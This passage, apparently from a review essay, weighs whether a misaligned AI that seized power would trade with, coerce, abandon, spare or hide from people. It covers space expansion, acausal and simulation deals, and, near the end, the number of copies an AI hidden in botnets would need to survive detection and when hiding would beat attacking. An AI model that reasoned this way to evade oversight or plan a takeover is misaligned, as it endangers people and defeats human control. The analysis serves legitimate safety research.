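The result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI that steals everything will earn less afterwards. Patience protects people only while the AI has no more productive use for the resources they occupy. Suppose it could use the seized land and equipment to produce 50 tonnes per period with its own machines. It would then get 100 tonnes followed by 50 in every later period, instead of 40 in each, and it would steal however patient it was. If building the machines took several years, a patient AI would be more willing to wait for them than an impatient one.

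Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI and says it would have little reason to steal, though its pollution could still do great harm. People might then pay it to pollute less. But an AI that needs no workers may still want land and sunlight, and it could seize whatever people offered as payment. In the model, the AI also cannot kill people to stop them from building a rival. The model treats humanity as a single player that can flee or withhold its work, but a real AI could reward individuals who cooperated or force people to work.

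### Replacing people with better trading partners

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us* partly in reply to Grace. His argument that an AI would keep people only until it could make something better from their atoms also applies to trade, since humans are "probably not the optimal trading partners". Trade would therefore protect people only if it were more profitable than anything else the AI could do with the same resources.

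The argument is stronger if it concerns the land and energy people use, because an AI could build better partners from other matter while people carried on working. People would still be safe only as long as replacements couldn't produce enough extra from the same land and energy to make up for the resources spent removing them. An AI short of workers might find people worth keeping for years, but one that could build workers easily would have little use for them unless it could gain from a deal to avoid a fight.

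### Forced labour and manipulation

An AI that needs people's work has a reason to get it using as few resources as it can, which might mean using force. Thompson accepts that the ruler in the model could be a slave-owner, and argues that self-interest would still lead the ruler to provide food, education and health care where these raised output. It would also have a reason to avoid torture that made people less productive. But by the same reasoning, it would use torture or terror if they raised output, and it would have no reason to feed people too old or ill to work.

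The fewer workers an AI needs, the more easily it can coerce them. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with an AI that directed all their work through earpieces, and tens of millions of them could bring it down by refusing to work. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, it could rely on prisoners or willing defectors.

Many of the people an AI used might not know what they were working for. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into building the infrastructure they need, possibly in secret. A misaligned system does this in the fictional scenario AI 2027. Engineers could help make themselves unnecessary by building an automated chip factory for ordinary wages. Binder fears a similar loss of influence under human rulers. Governments have had to give some consideration to their citizens because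 they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and full automation could remove that need, much as oil revenue already does in some countries.

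## The view that an AI would leave Earth and ignore people

An AI that no longer needed people's work might move away from them instead of killing them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group developed neural networks that Google and Apple later used for translation and speech recognition, has predicted for decades that most advanced AIs will end up in space. On this view, people would survive because space would suit the AIs better than Earth.

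### What space offers a machine

Most of the solar system's energy and material is beyond Earth, which gets a sliver of the Sun's light and has about 0.2% of the planets' combined mass. The asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass, yet it contains roughly two million times as much material as all the buildings, roads and machines on Earth. In *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for Scientific American's blog network, Schmidhuber argued that space is hostile to people but suits robots designed for it. He expects self-copying robot factories to spread through the asteroid belt, and their descendants to transform the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

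Leaving Earth could also spare an AI some trouble with people. In an older prediction collected by Elon University, a writer named Platt reasoned that robots would look for cheap energy and raw materials where there was as little regulation as possible. They could find both in the asteroid belt, where nobody enforces rules on pollution, noise or safety. An AI there would be hard to attack because the journey is long. NASA's Dawn probe took nearly four years to reach the asteroid Vesta.

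### Protection through lack of interest

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be fascinated at first by life and the civilisation that produced them. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, adding that this should give people some protection in the long run. He told the consulting firm BCG that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. He said that frogs are interested in other frogs, and that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter.

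An AI with no interest in people wouldn't set out to study, control or hurt them, but it could still harm them as a side effect of what it does, just as builders with no interest in ants pour concrete over their nests. Curiosity might also be one of an AI's few reasons to keep people alive, and on Schmidhuber's account that reason disappears once the AI understands them.

Schmidhuber doesn't expect every AI to leave. He told Tian (*Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2024) that "almost all AIs" would soon be far from Earth, and on the podcast he spoke of trillions of different types. If one type in a million stayed, people would share the planet with at least a million types. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also predicted that users would give AIs many goals that partly conflict with human ones, and that physical resources would help decide which AIs multiplied. That competition would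 favour AIs willing to use resources on Earth as well as in space.

### The argument from biology

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even a misaligned AI would probably not wipe out or subjugate people. When powerful agents have conflicting goals, he writes, they usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and almost everyone ignores plankton.

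He explains avoidance by arguing that destroying an opponent takes more effort the further it goes, because the survivors adapt and fight back more desperately. Criminal gangs and large companies therefore often look for new markets instead of trying to destroy their rivals. An AI short of electricity might likewise invent a better way to collect energy, or share the existing supply with people to avoid a long conflict.

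Most of these examples don't fit an AI that is much stronger than people and wants the same things they do. Gangs and companies can retaliate against each other, and Brennan-Marquez calls the power difference between the wolves and the monkeys relatively small. Bees are far weaker than people but useful to them. Jellyfish and plankton are weak and mostly useless to people, but they live in water, where people rarely want to build. Rainforest species live on land that people do want, and Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that human indifference has left many of them much worse off. Counting species makes peaceful outcomes look typical partly because so many species live where people don't.

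Seneca Effect's *The Limits to AIs* draws a gloomier lesson from biology by applying Gause's law to people and AIs. The law holds that two species living off the same resources in the same way can't coexist indefinitely, and the article says people have had no competitor in their niche since the Neanderthals disappeared. But the law also gives some support to the idea that AIs would leave Earth, because a weaker competitor can survive in a niche that the stronger one doesn't want. The article notes that some Western carmakers are finding a market in vintage sports cars, which hold little interest for their more efficient Chinese rivals. Earth could be such a niche for people if AIs had little use for it.

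In reply to the worry about unequal power, Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability would make people easier to avoid as well as easier to eliminate. He concludes that capability alone can't settle which an AI would choose. This accounts for the effort each option takes, but not for what the AI would gain by having Earth to itself. Suppose that avoiding people takes an AI 100 units of effort, killing them takes 120, and the land and materials they occupy are worth 10. Subtracting that gain leaves a net cost of 110 for killing them, so the AI avoids them. If it becomes ten times as capable, the effort falls to 10 for avoiding people and 12 for killing them. The net cost of killing them is now only 2, so the AI kills them. As the effort for both options approaches zero, the choice depends more and more on whether people occupy anything the AI wants.

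### What it would take to leave

An AI would need an industrial base on Earth to start its journey. Schmidhuber explained to Tian that a 3D printer can print some of its own parts but can't fully copy itself without many other machines and people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he writes that full self-improvement will require self-improving hardware as well as software. An AI that planned to leave for good would therefore need to become self-sufficient first. Until then, it would have the same reasons as any other dependent AI to keep people working.

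The AI would next have to launch machines, and the damage would depend on how much it took with it. A large methane-fuelled rocket burns very roughly ten tonnes of methane for every tonne it puts into low orbit, so lifting a billion tonnes of equipment would take most of the energy the world economy uses in a year. But an AI might need to lift very little. Suppose it sent up a 10,000-tonne factory that could build copies of itself from asteroids, and the factories' total mass doubled every year. After 27 years they would outweigh everything people have built on Earth.

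Such a factory would be extremely hard to design. Early versions might make their own metal parts and solar panels but import computer chips from Earth, since chips are light and need the most elaborate factories. The AI would then have a reason to keep control of Earth's chip industry, and perhaps of the people who run it, long after most of its machines had left.

People would be in the most danger while the AI was building its base. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would begin on Earth, and that the most straightforward way to get them would be to extract Earth's resources until nobody could live there. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that an AI could level cities to make room for data centres and use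 the rubble as building material. The example of the small factory suggests that an AI could leave without doing anything so destructive, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to do only the minimum. Earth already has mines, power stations and roads, so for some years the AI might grow faster by expanding here than by starting again on an asteroid.

The launches could also start a conflict, because governments might not want an AI to build an industry beyond their reach and later return with far greater power. If the AI expected them to interfere, it would have a reason to disable their armed forces before it left. It might also worry that the people it left behind would build a rival. But perhaps nobody would try to stop it, since its departure could begin as an ordinary commercial project. Companies are already trying to put data centres in space.

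### Earth as well as space

An AI could go into space without giving up Earth. The online supplement compares this to how people treat chimpanzees. People have plenty of land of their own, and many of them care about chimpanzees, yet both species of chimpanzee are endangered because other people want their forests for wood and farmland.

This reply refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because there are so many resources beyond Earth, but it doesn't show that an AI would take Earth at every stage. While people could still bomb its factories, an asteroid might be easier to use than a defended continent, and an AI could reasonably take the asteroid first. But its reason for leaving Earth alone would weaken as it grew stronger. An AI that left peacefully could come back for Earth a few decades later, when people could no longer resist.

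It could also harm people without coming back. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth is could block the light that crops need. Collectors in the asteroid belt, about 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth, would never shade the planet, but they would warm it. Sunlight at that distance delivers about 187 watts per square metre. If collectors there caught 4% of the Sun's output and gave off the energy as heat equally from both faces, Earth would receive about

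0.04 × 187 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.7 watts

of extra heat on each square metre of its surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect. A complete shell would add about 187 watts, because heat radiated inwards from one side would warm the other side instead of escaping, and Earth's average temperature would rise by roughly 45°C. The AI could prevent this by making the collectors shed their heat outwards only, but they would then run hotter and less efficiently.

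An AI that started in space with as much power as the world economy uses now, and doubled its consumption every year, would need about 40 years to reach 4% of the Sun's output and less than five more to reach all of it. People could therefore live for decades beside an AI that seemed to have left them alone, and then have only a few years between the first noticeable warming and the loss of a habitable planet.

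### Limited goals and other reasons to stay away

An AI with modest needs might never grow that large. It could generate as much power as the world economy now uses with about 60,000 square kilometres of solar panels in space, at Earth's distance from the Sun. Panels on that scale, roughly the area of Croatia, would have no measurable effect on Earth. If generating the same power on the ground meant competing with people for land, an AI that needed no more would have good reason to leave Earth and little reason to return.

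The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), thinks an AI that could rewrite its own utility function could make itself this easy to satisfy. It could give itself a "bliss point" beyond which more water, energy or land would be worth nothing to it. Smith compares this with rich societies, whose consumption has shifted from goods to services. He also suggests developing space so that people and AIs have less to compete over.

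Smith's argument works for an AI whose final goal is to feel satisfied, but not for one that wants something in the world, such as more digits of pi, because that AI would have a reason to protect its goal from change. Developers would have to build the limit into such an AI before it could resist the change.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a limit would hold, because a single unlimited goal would be enough to undo it. They argue that even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. If its goal counts a 99.9% chance of success as good enough, however, the AI has no reason to build those defences. The limit would also have to apply to every self-copying factory the AI sent out, since a single line of factories without it could outgrow all the others.

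People would also be safer if the AI's goal concerned somewhere other than Earth. In *Lower stakes alignment scenario*, the AI researcher Alex Turner describes robots that seek power and eventually fight because they are in each other's way. He considers a universe split into two halves as a possible exception. An AI that cared only about what happened around another star would come close to this separation once it had left. Before leaving, it would still want Earth's resources for the journey, and it might later want the Sun's energy to send more machines. People might also leave Earth. A contributor to Centauri Dreams (2025), a site about space exploration, hopes the whole biosphere will eventually extend beyond Earth, which could bring people into competition with AIs that had gone there to avoid them.

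An AI might also want to keep away from people. If it wanted distance only because people were dangerous, the wish would fade as they became less of a threat. If it wanted distance for its own sake, the wish would last longer, but an AI that wanted no people nearby could achieve that by leaving or by killing everyone. People would be safe from it only if it wanted to leave them undisturbed, which would mean it cared slightly about what happens to them.

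## The view that slight concern for people would be enough to spare them

An AI that cared only slightly about people might still spare them, because it would lose very little by doing so. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. The AI would do better to spare them if it valued their survival more than that. Christiano therefore thinks the debate should focus much more on whether an AI would care about people a tiny amount than on what it could do with their land and sunlight. By the same reasoning, an AI that slightly preferred people dead would have just as little reason to spare them.

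Christiano compared these shares with what people spend on things they barely care about. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100 and a billionth is about $100,000. He thinks humanity would willingly pay much more than $100 a year to help aliens, treat fictional characters well or respect gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, a billionth of their income is one cent every 200 years.

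Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault is consistent with this, because it was about whether a rich agent would want to spend the money. Human spending shows that a mind with many preferences can easily give away a billionth of what it has, but is weaker evidence that an AI's preferences would include concern for people.

### The cost of waiting

The main drawback of sparing people would probably be delay, since an AI that kept Earth livable would have to build more slowly or build elsewhere. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay the AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which is close to Christiano's guess of about a month. Some galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay because the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

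Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, worked out how fast this happens. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years, which includes about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

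3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. The share lost is nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed down to 2% of the speed of light. The losses from a month's delay and a year's delay both fall within Christiano's range, and it would take five years to lose a billionth.

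Even these tiny shares are enormous amounts. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A month's delay would therefore lose at least 17 billion stars, or about two for every person alive, while giving up the Sun for ever would lose only one star.

Ord's rate is based on the assumption that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but some evidence casts doubt on that model. Even if the model is wrong, an AI that waited would lose energy, because stars burn fuel whether or not anyone collects their light. The Sun has about five billion years left, so an AI that began collecting its light a month late would again lose about one part in 60 billion.

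Sparing people could also put the AI at risk. Ord points out that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if waiting improved its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, if leaving people alive gave an AI a one in a billion chance of losing everything, that risk would be as bad for it as a five-year delay. Christiano expects a powerful AI to keep the risk well below that. An AI that had only just seized power might not be able to, and slight concern would then be too weak to protect anyone.

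### Preserving Earth, sheltering people or copying them

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth as it is. Greenblatt ranks three ways of doing so by the amount of resources each would take. The last column converts each amount into a delay at Ord's rate.

| What the AI preserves | What could happen to Earth | Share of the AI's eventual resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
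| Earth's environment | It stays livable | Probably under a billionth | Under five years |
| People, in shelters | The oceans boil and other life dies | Less than preserving Earth | Probably under a month |
| Digital copies of people | Anything | Perhaps a trillionth, or less | About two days |

The AI would make the digital copies, known as uploads, by scanning people's brains and running them as software. Greenblatt counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would be content with it after thinking it over. An AI that cared enough about people to accept a week's delay might upload everyone and let the oceans boil, and many people would regard that as being killed.

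Greenblatt thinks slight concern could save people from the side effects of industrial growth, but probably not from an AI that found killing useful for seizing power or that actively wanted people dead. In those cases, keeping people alive would have to be one of the AI's main priorities.

### Concern left over from training

Training could leave an AI with some concern for people even if its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. Christiano notes that people would have created the AI, dealt with it and seemed for a while to be important actors in its world. He sees many ways this history could make it care a little about them. The idea of free people getting what they want also comes up regularly in the human writing developers use for training.

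In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to value an idea just from encountering it often. They suspect that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and life in tribes. They add that an AI that adopted ideas indiscriminately would care about as much for Hell as for Heaven. They also expect that most preferences acquired this way wouldn't survive once the AI began to reflect on itself and change its own code.

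Their first doubt is reasonable, but developers also reward an AI for helping people, which is a more direct way to produce concern than exposing it to ideas about them. The AI might still learn to value only the reward. The second doubt depends on what kind of preference the AI has. If it cared about people as a final goal, even a minor one, it would have the same reason to protect that goal as any other. A loose habit of being helpful would be easier to lose.

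A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised the further difficulty that a takeover would be evidence that the AI doesn't care about people. Making an AI care about people for their own sake would require much of its training to go right, and if it had gone that well, the AI probably wouldn't have seized power. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, though, because an AI could want power for other reasons and still be willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people.

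### Payment from aliens

Even an indifferent AI might preserve people, or the brain recordings that Soares mentions, if it expected to meet aliens who would trade resources for them. Greenblatt argues that only a tiny fraction of alien civilisations would need to care about human survival, provided those that did spent a reasonable share of their resources on it. The AI wouldn't have to know that such aliens existed, since even a small chance of a large return could justify the few resources needed to preserve people.

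The same commenter replied that the aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, one that made them regret the absence of humans so much that a trillion happy beings somewhere else wouldn't make up for it. They might also be satisfied with recordings of people, which the AI could store using far fewer resources than it would need to look after eight billion people. The prospect of alien buyers is therefore a better reason to expect an AI to keep records of people than to expect it to leave them alone on Earth.

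### Acausal trade and simulations

Some writers think an AI could have a reason to bargain with beings it will never meet, through what is called acausal trade. This is cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict one another. Suppose two civilisations in unreachable parts of the universe each value something that the other could easily provide. If each can predict that the other will provide it only in return, both have a reason to do so, although neither can ever check that the other did.

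In a related idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, an AI might reason that many distant agents think as it does and will probably make the same choice. Being generous to other agents' values would then give it evidence that they are being generous to its own. Christiano thinks this argument is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. Soares says it has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

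Acausal trade becomes more concrete if the AI suspects that its world is a simulation. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". David Matolcsi developed it into a detailed plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose humanity, or a similar species, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles much of the universe. That superintelligence could run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI, and watch what happens when a misaligned AI takes over.

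To pass the test, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It would also have to change its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before it was clever enough to find out whether its world was real. An AI that passed would receive ten planets in the real universe, while one that failed could expect at most a computer server to run on. Matolcsi would reduce the reward according to how many people the AI killed during its takeover, and would give only two planets if it preserved people as uploads.

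Let *p* be the probability that the AI assigns to being in such a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets when the world is simulated and gives up one planet, Earth, when the world is real. Sparing them is the better bet when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

or when *p* is more than one in eleven. Matolcsi expects the AI to assign a higher probability than that, because simulated takeovers could greatly outnumber real ones.

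Ten planets would be too small a reward for sparing people if doing so delayed the AI. A month's delay in the real universe would lose the AI at least 17 billion stars, so the simulators would have to offer much more. If civilisations that succeeded were about as common as those that failed, each successful one could probably make up for the loss by setting aside roughly a sixty-billionth of its resources, divided among all the AIs that passed its tests.

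Matolcsi's post answers several objections that Soares has made to deals of this kind. Soares suggests that humanity's failure might already be almost certain. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch. If people would survive only after 75 lucky coin flips in a row, the surviving branches would make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total, and the people in them could hardly obtain a single star for those in the other branches by trading everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are so bad. The plan could also include branches that separated from this one 200 years ago, in which people might have prepared better.

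Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what a distant AI wanted, since it might value paperclips, gold obelisks or anything else. Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem by letting the AI use its ten planets almost as it likes. Soares's third objection is that the survivors might prefer to spend their resources on themselves. Matolcsi answers that a few willing people could provide the resources for the simulations, and promises to be one of them. Matolcsi says the main purpose of the post is to give future AIs evidence that such people exist.

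These objections don't refute the plan, but it relies on a lot of guesswork by the AI. The AI would have to take the possibility of a simulation seriously and conclude that the simulators wanted it to spare people. Other simulators might reward something else. Matolcsi argues that friendly descendants of humanity would have at least as much reason to simulate this period as anyone else. That is plausible, but nobody knows how an AI would weigh it. Matolcsi accepts that the plan is not a sure defence and that a takeover could still be very violent.

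### An altered substitute for people

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he expects it to build an improved copy of humanity to suit its own tastes, and he counts that as killing people. He compares this with how people might preserve nature. With enough power, they might remove the suffering of wild animals and make the landscape look better, until little of the original was left.

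In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines a case closer to present-day training, in which an AI runs crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

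This objection is strong if the AI wants there to be humans in general. Living people are unlikely to be the best possible version of whatever it values, and it could replace them with something it liked more. The objection is weaker if the AI cares what existing people want. They could tell it they didn't want to be altered or replaced, and an AI that ignored them would be failing by its own standard. Slight concern could therefore protect people, but only if it were concern for existing people and their wishes.

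### Caring a little and giving a little

Even the right kind of concern might not lead an AI to give anything up. Christiano measures concern by the share of its resources an AI would sacrifice, but an AI might not base its decisions on shares. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. It would lose eight billion units by killing all eight billion people, so it would give up to eight million stars to save them.

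The commenter thinks this is enough for the AI to accept slower growth for people's sake. It isn't enough at Ord's rate, because a month's delay would lose at least 17 billion stars, about 2,000 times as many as the AI would give up. The AI would wait only about twenty minutes. Although it cares about people in an ordinary sense, it would let them all die because the universe is so large.

The result changes if extra stars become less valuable to the AI as it acquires more of them. If every doubling of its resources is worth the same amount to it, a month's delay loses it about a forty-billionth of the value of one doubling, however many stars there are. A very slight concern for people could outweigh that. The same is true of an AI whose goals each have a fixed budget, including one for people.

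An AI might also rule out killing people without weighing what it would gain. Many people wouldn't kill a stranger for a million dollars, or even a billion. The objection therefore holds for an AI that simply adds up stars, but not for one with diminishing returns, separate budgets or firm limits on its conduct. Christiano's argument works only if the AI has at least one of these features, so a faint preference for human survival isn't always enough.

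### Impatience, competition and neglect

Ord's rate measures how much an AI loses by delay if it values the distant future as much as the present. An impatient AI would lose much more. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of what it wanted, some 250 million times as much as it would lose from the galaxies. Greenblatt agrees that slight concern might not be enough to spare people in such a case, but also expects impatient AIs to be less interested in seizing power, since much of the value would fade before they finished, and more willing to accept deals from people.

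Competition could have a similar effect on a patient AI. If industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would from then on have about 6% less industry than an equally fast rival that didn't pause. That might be enough to lose a war, and Christiano considers war the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this problem by all agreeing to wait, so the objection applies only if they can't make such an agreement or can't trust one another to keep it.

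Greenblatt also considers an AI that cares slightly about people but never gets round to protecting them. Human organisations are very bad at tiny tasks unrelated to their other work. An AI that was rebuilding the solar system might do better, because it would already be planning what to do with Earth. Greenblatt thinks neglect is possible but unlikely. It is less of a threat than impatience or competition, either of which could lead an AI to kill people it cared about even if it made no mistake.

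### Whether slight concern is as hard to create as full alignment

Soares claims that even slight concern for people is almost as hard to create as full alignment. In support, he cites the orthogonality thesis and the idea that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one of them could ruin the result. Yudkowsky illustrates this fragility with a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It would find the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever.

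That would be a terrible future, but the people in it would be alive. The example shows that an AI would need to get much less right to spare people than to give them a good life. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle the matter either, since it is only about which minds are possible.

Part of Soares's claim still holds. To spare people, an AI's concern has to be directed at people who exist, affect what the AI does when the stakes are enormous, and persist as the AI changes itself. Developers can't reliably produce such concern, and an AI that behaves kindly today may not have it. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way. But the difficulty of producing such concern on purpose doesn't show that it won't arise by accident.

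## The view that an AI would copy itself and stay hidden in networks

An AI that expected to lose a conflict with people could avoid it by hiding. It might copy itself onto computers that nobody watches closely, so that switching off a single machine wouldn't stop it, and do nothing to attract attention. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a warning by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets. A botnet is a network of compromised devices that someone runs without their owners' knowledge. Criminals often build botnets with worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without human input. An AI might use the same methods to keep itself running, and could go unnoticed for years.

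### Copies as insurance

An AI that wants more digits of pi has no reason to care which machine calculates them, so it could use copies of itself as insurance. Suppose people search for the AI and have a 90% chance of finding each copy, whatever happens to the others. A single copy would survive only one time in ten. If there are 44 copies, the chance that people find all of them is

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097,

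or just under 1%. They would still find about 40 copies on average, but the AI needs only one survivor. With 88 copies, the chance of finding them all falls below one in 10,000.

The calculation fails if the copies share a weakness, which is likely because they run the same software and behave in similar ways. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defenders discover something that exposes every copy, such as a pattern in network traffic. If they don't, they have an 80% chance of finding each copy. Each copy still faces a 90% chance of discovery overall, but the chance that defenders find all 44 is now slightly over 50%. Adding more copies can't bring it below 50%.

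The AI could reduce this risk by making its copies different from one another. But this might accidentally change their goals, and a copy with different goals would be a rival. The AI could also keep some copies switched off in storage, which would make them harder to detect, but they couldn't do any computing while they were off.

More copies also make the AI's existence harder to keep secret. If people have a 1% chance of noticing each copy in a given month, they have a 36% chance of noticing at least one of 44 copies that month. With 1,000 copies, they would almost certainly notice one within the month. An AI that nobody suspects might therefore keep very few copies and start making many only after people begin looking for it.

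An AI needs its own files to copy itself. Companies guard the files of their best models, so one of those models would have to steal them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and copies of its files are already on so many disks that no government could delete them all. These copies do nothing until someone or something sets them up on a suitable computer, so experiments on self-replication test whether an AI can set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

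### Hiding to gain strength

An AI might hide until it had better odds of winning a conflict with people. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of winning today and a 60% chance in two years, and that people have a 2% chance of discovering and destroying it in each month that it waits. It would have a 62% chance of lasting two years, so waiting would give it about a 37% chance of winning overall, compared with 10% if it attacked today. If the monthly risk were 10%, waiting would give it only a 5% chance, and it would do better to attack immediately.

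The AI's odds might not improve, however, because it would have far less computing power than the companies building its competitors. A botnet called Kimwolf infected over two million devices, most of them cheap Android TV boxes. A network that large would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). One large data centre can hold more than 100,000 such chips. An AI hidden in household devices would fall further behind with each new generation of models, and people could use those models to hunt for it.

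A hidden AI might do better by earning or stealing money and renting suitable computers, though this would leave payment records. It might also expect the world to become easier to seize as people automate their factories and armies. Waiting makes sense only if these opportunities grow faster than people's defences.

### Hiding for good

Some AIs might aim only to continue existing. A criminal or prankster could instruct an AI to keep itself running and spread, and it would succeed by remaining on the network. Such an AI would seem to have little reason to harm anyone, since it could achieve its goal with a little electricity and some neglected devices.

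But an AI that wants to survive may also come to want control over people. If people had a 1% chance of destroying it each year, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. An AI that wanted to exist for as long as possible would have a reason to remove that risk, so it might begin to gather strength, like an AI that was hiding only until it could win. An AI would be more likely to stay hidden permanently if its goal had a limit, such as running until a certain date, or if it was too simple to plan far ahead.

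While hiding, either kind of AI would have some interest in its hosts' prosperity. It would depend on people to buy devices, power them and keep the internet running, so a nuclear war or a collapse of the electricity grid could destroy it. It would also have a reason to use each device lightly, because an owner might replace a television that kept freezing. Similarly, a parasite that kills its host too quickly may die before it can spread. But where new hosts are plentiful and easy to reach, a more damaging strain can spread faster than a mild one. Rival AIs competing for the same devices might likewise use them more heavily than a single AI would.

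The AI could have this interest in prosperity without caring about people. It would want devices to work, but it would be better off if their owners never installed security updates and governments distrusted each other too much to organise a joint search. It would also stop needing its hosts if it became self-sufficient.

### Copying without a motive

AIs could spread through networks even if none of them wanted to survive. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection can act on AIs as it does on living things, wherever individuals differ, pass on their traits and have traits that affect how many successors they leave. Hendrycks was mainly concerned that competition between companies and between armies could favour AIs that gain influence and escape restrictions. The same reasoning applies to AIs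 that copy themselves across a network.

Suppose one copy in a thousand has a quirk, such as restarting itself after an error, that leads it to leave 10% more successors per generation than the others. The ratio of copies with the quirk to copies without it grows by 10% each generation, so half the population has the quirk after about 72 generations, or about seven months if a generation lasts three days. Someone who examined the population at that point might conclude that the AIs were trying to survive, although the quirk had spread only because it produced more copies.

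Selection needs differences between copies to act on, and computers normally copy files exactly. Differences could arise if people modified an open-weight model, if an AI retrained its copies, or if each copy left notes for the next. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested such notes with small models, the models' success rate at a setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Useful information can therefore pass from one copy to the next, but the improvement came from accumulated notes and doesn't show that selection between competing copies took place.

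Selection could also favour AIs that people like. People delete programs that damage their computers and pay to run programs that help them, so the most numerous AIs might be useful ones. But people can affect which hidden copies survive only by finding and deleting them, which favours the copies that are hardest to find.

A hidden population can grow only if it gains copies faster than people delete them. Crawley and Tanaka model this with a group of *N* AIs that work together to add new members. Let *p*(*N*) be the probability that their joint attempt succeeds in a given period, *k* the number of new AIs that a success adds for each existing one, and *m* the share of existing AIs lost in the same period. The group is expected to grow when

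*k* × *p*(*N*) > *m*.

Suppose a group of AIs loses 20% of its members each period, and each success adds two AIs per member. The group needs a success rate above 10% to grow. If ten AIs working together succeed 5% of the time, they gain one member and lose two on average each period, so they die out. If a thousand succeed 20% of the time, they gain 400 and lose 200 on average, so the group grows even though each AI is no more capable than those in the smaller group.

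Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. If it applies to AIs, researchers who test a handful of copies could wrongly conclude that a large population would also die out. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't offer it as a forecast. It assumes that targets don't run out and that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one. The second assumption is doubtful for AIs in hiding, since people are more likely to notice a thousand copies than ten. A group of a thousand that lost 50% of its copies each period would shrink too.

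### Experiments on the ability to copy

Most experiments on self-replication measure capability (what a system can do when told to) rather than propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering separate parts of the process, such as obtaining resources and staying on a computer for a long time. They found no credible threat of self-replication at that point, although the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly.

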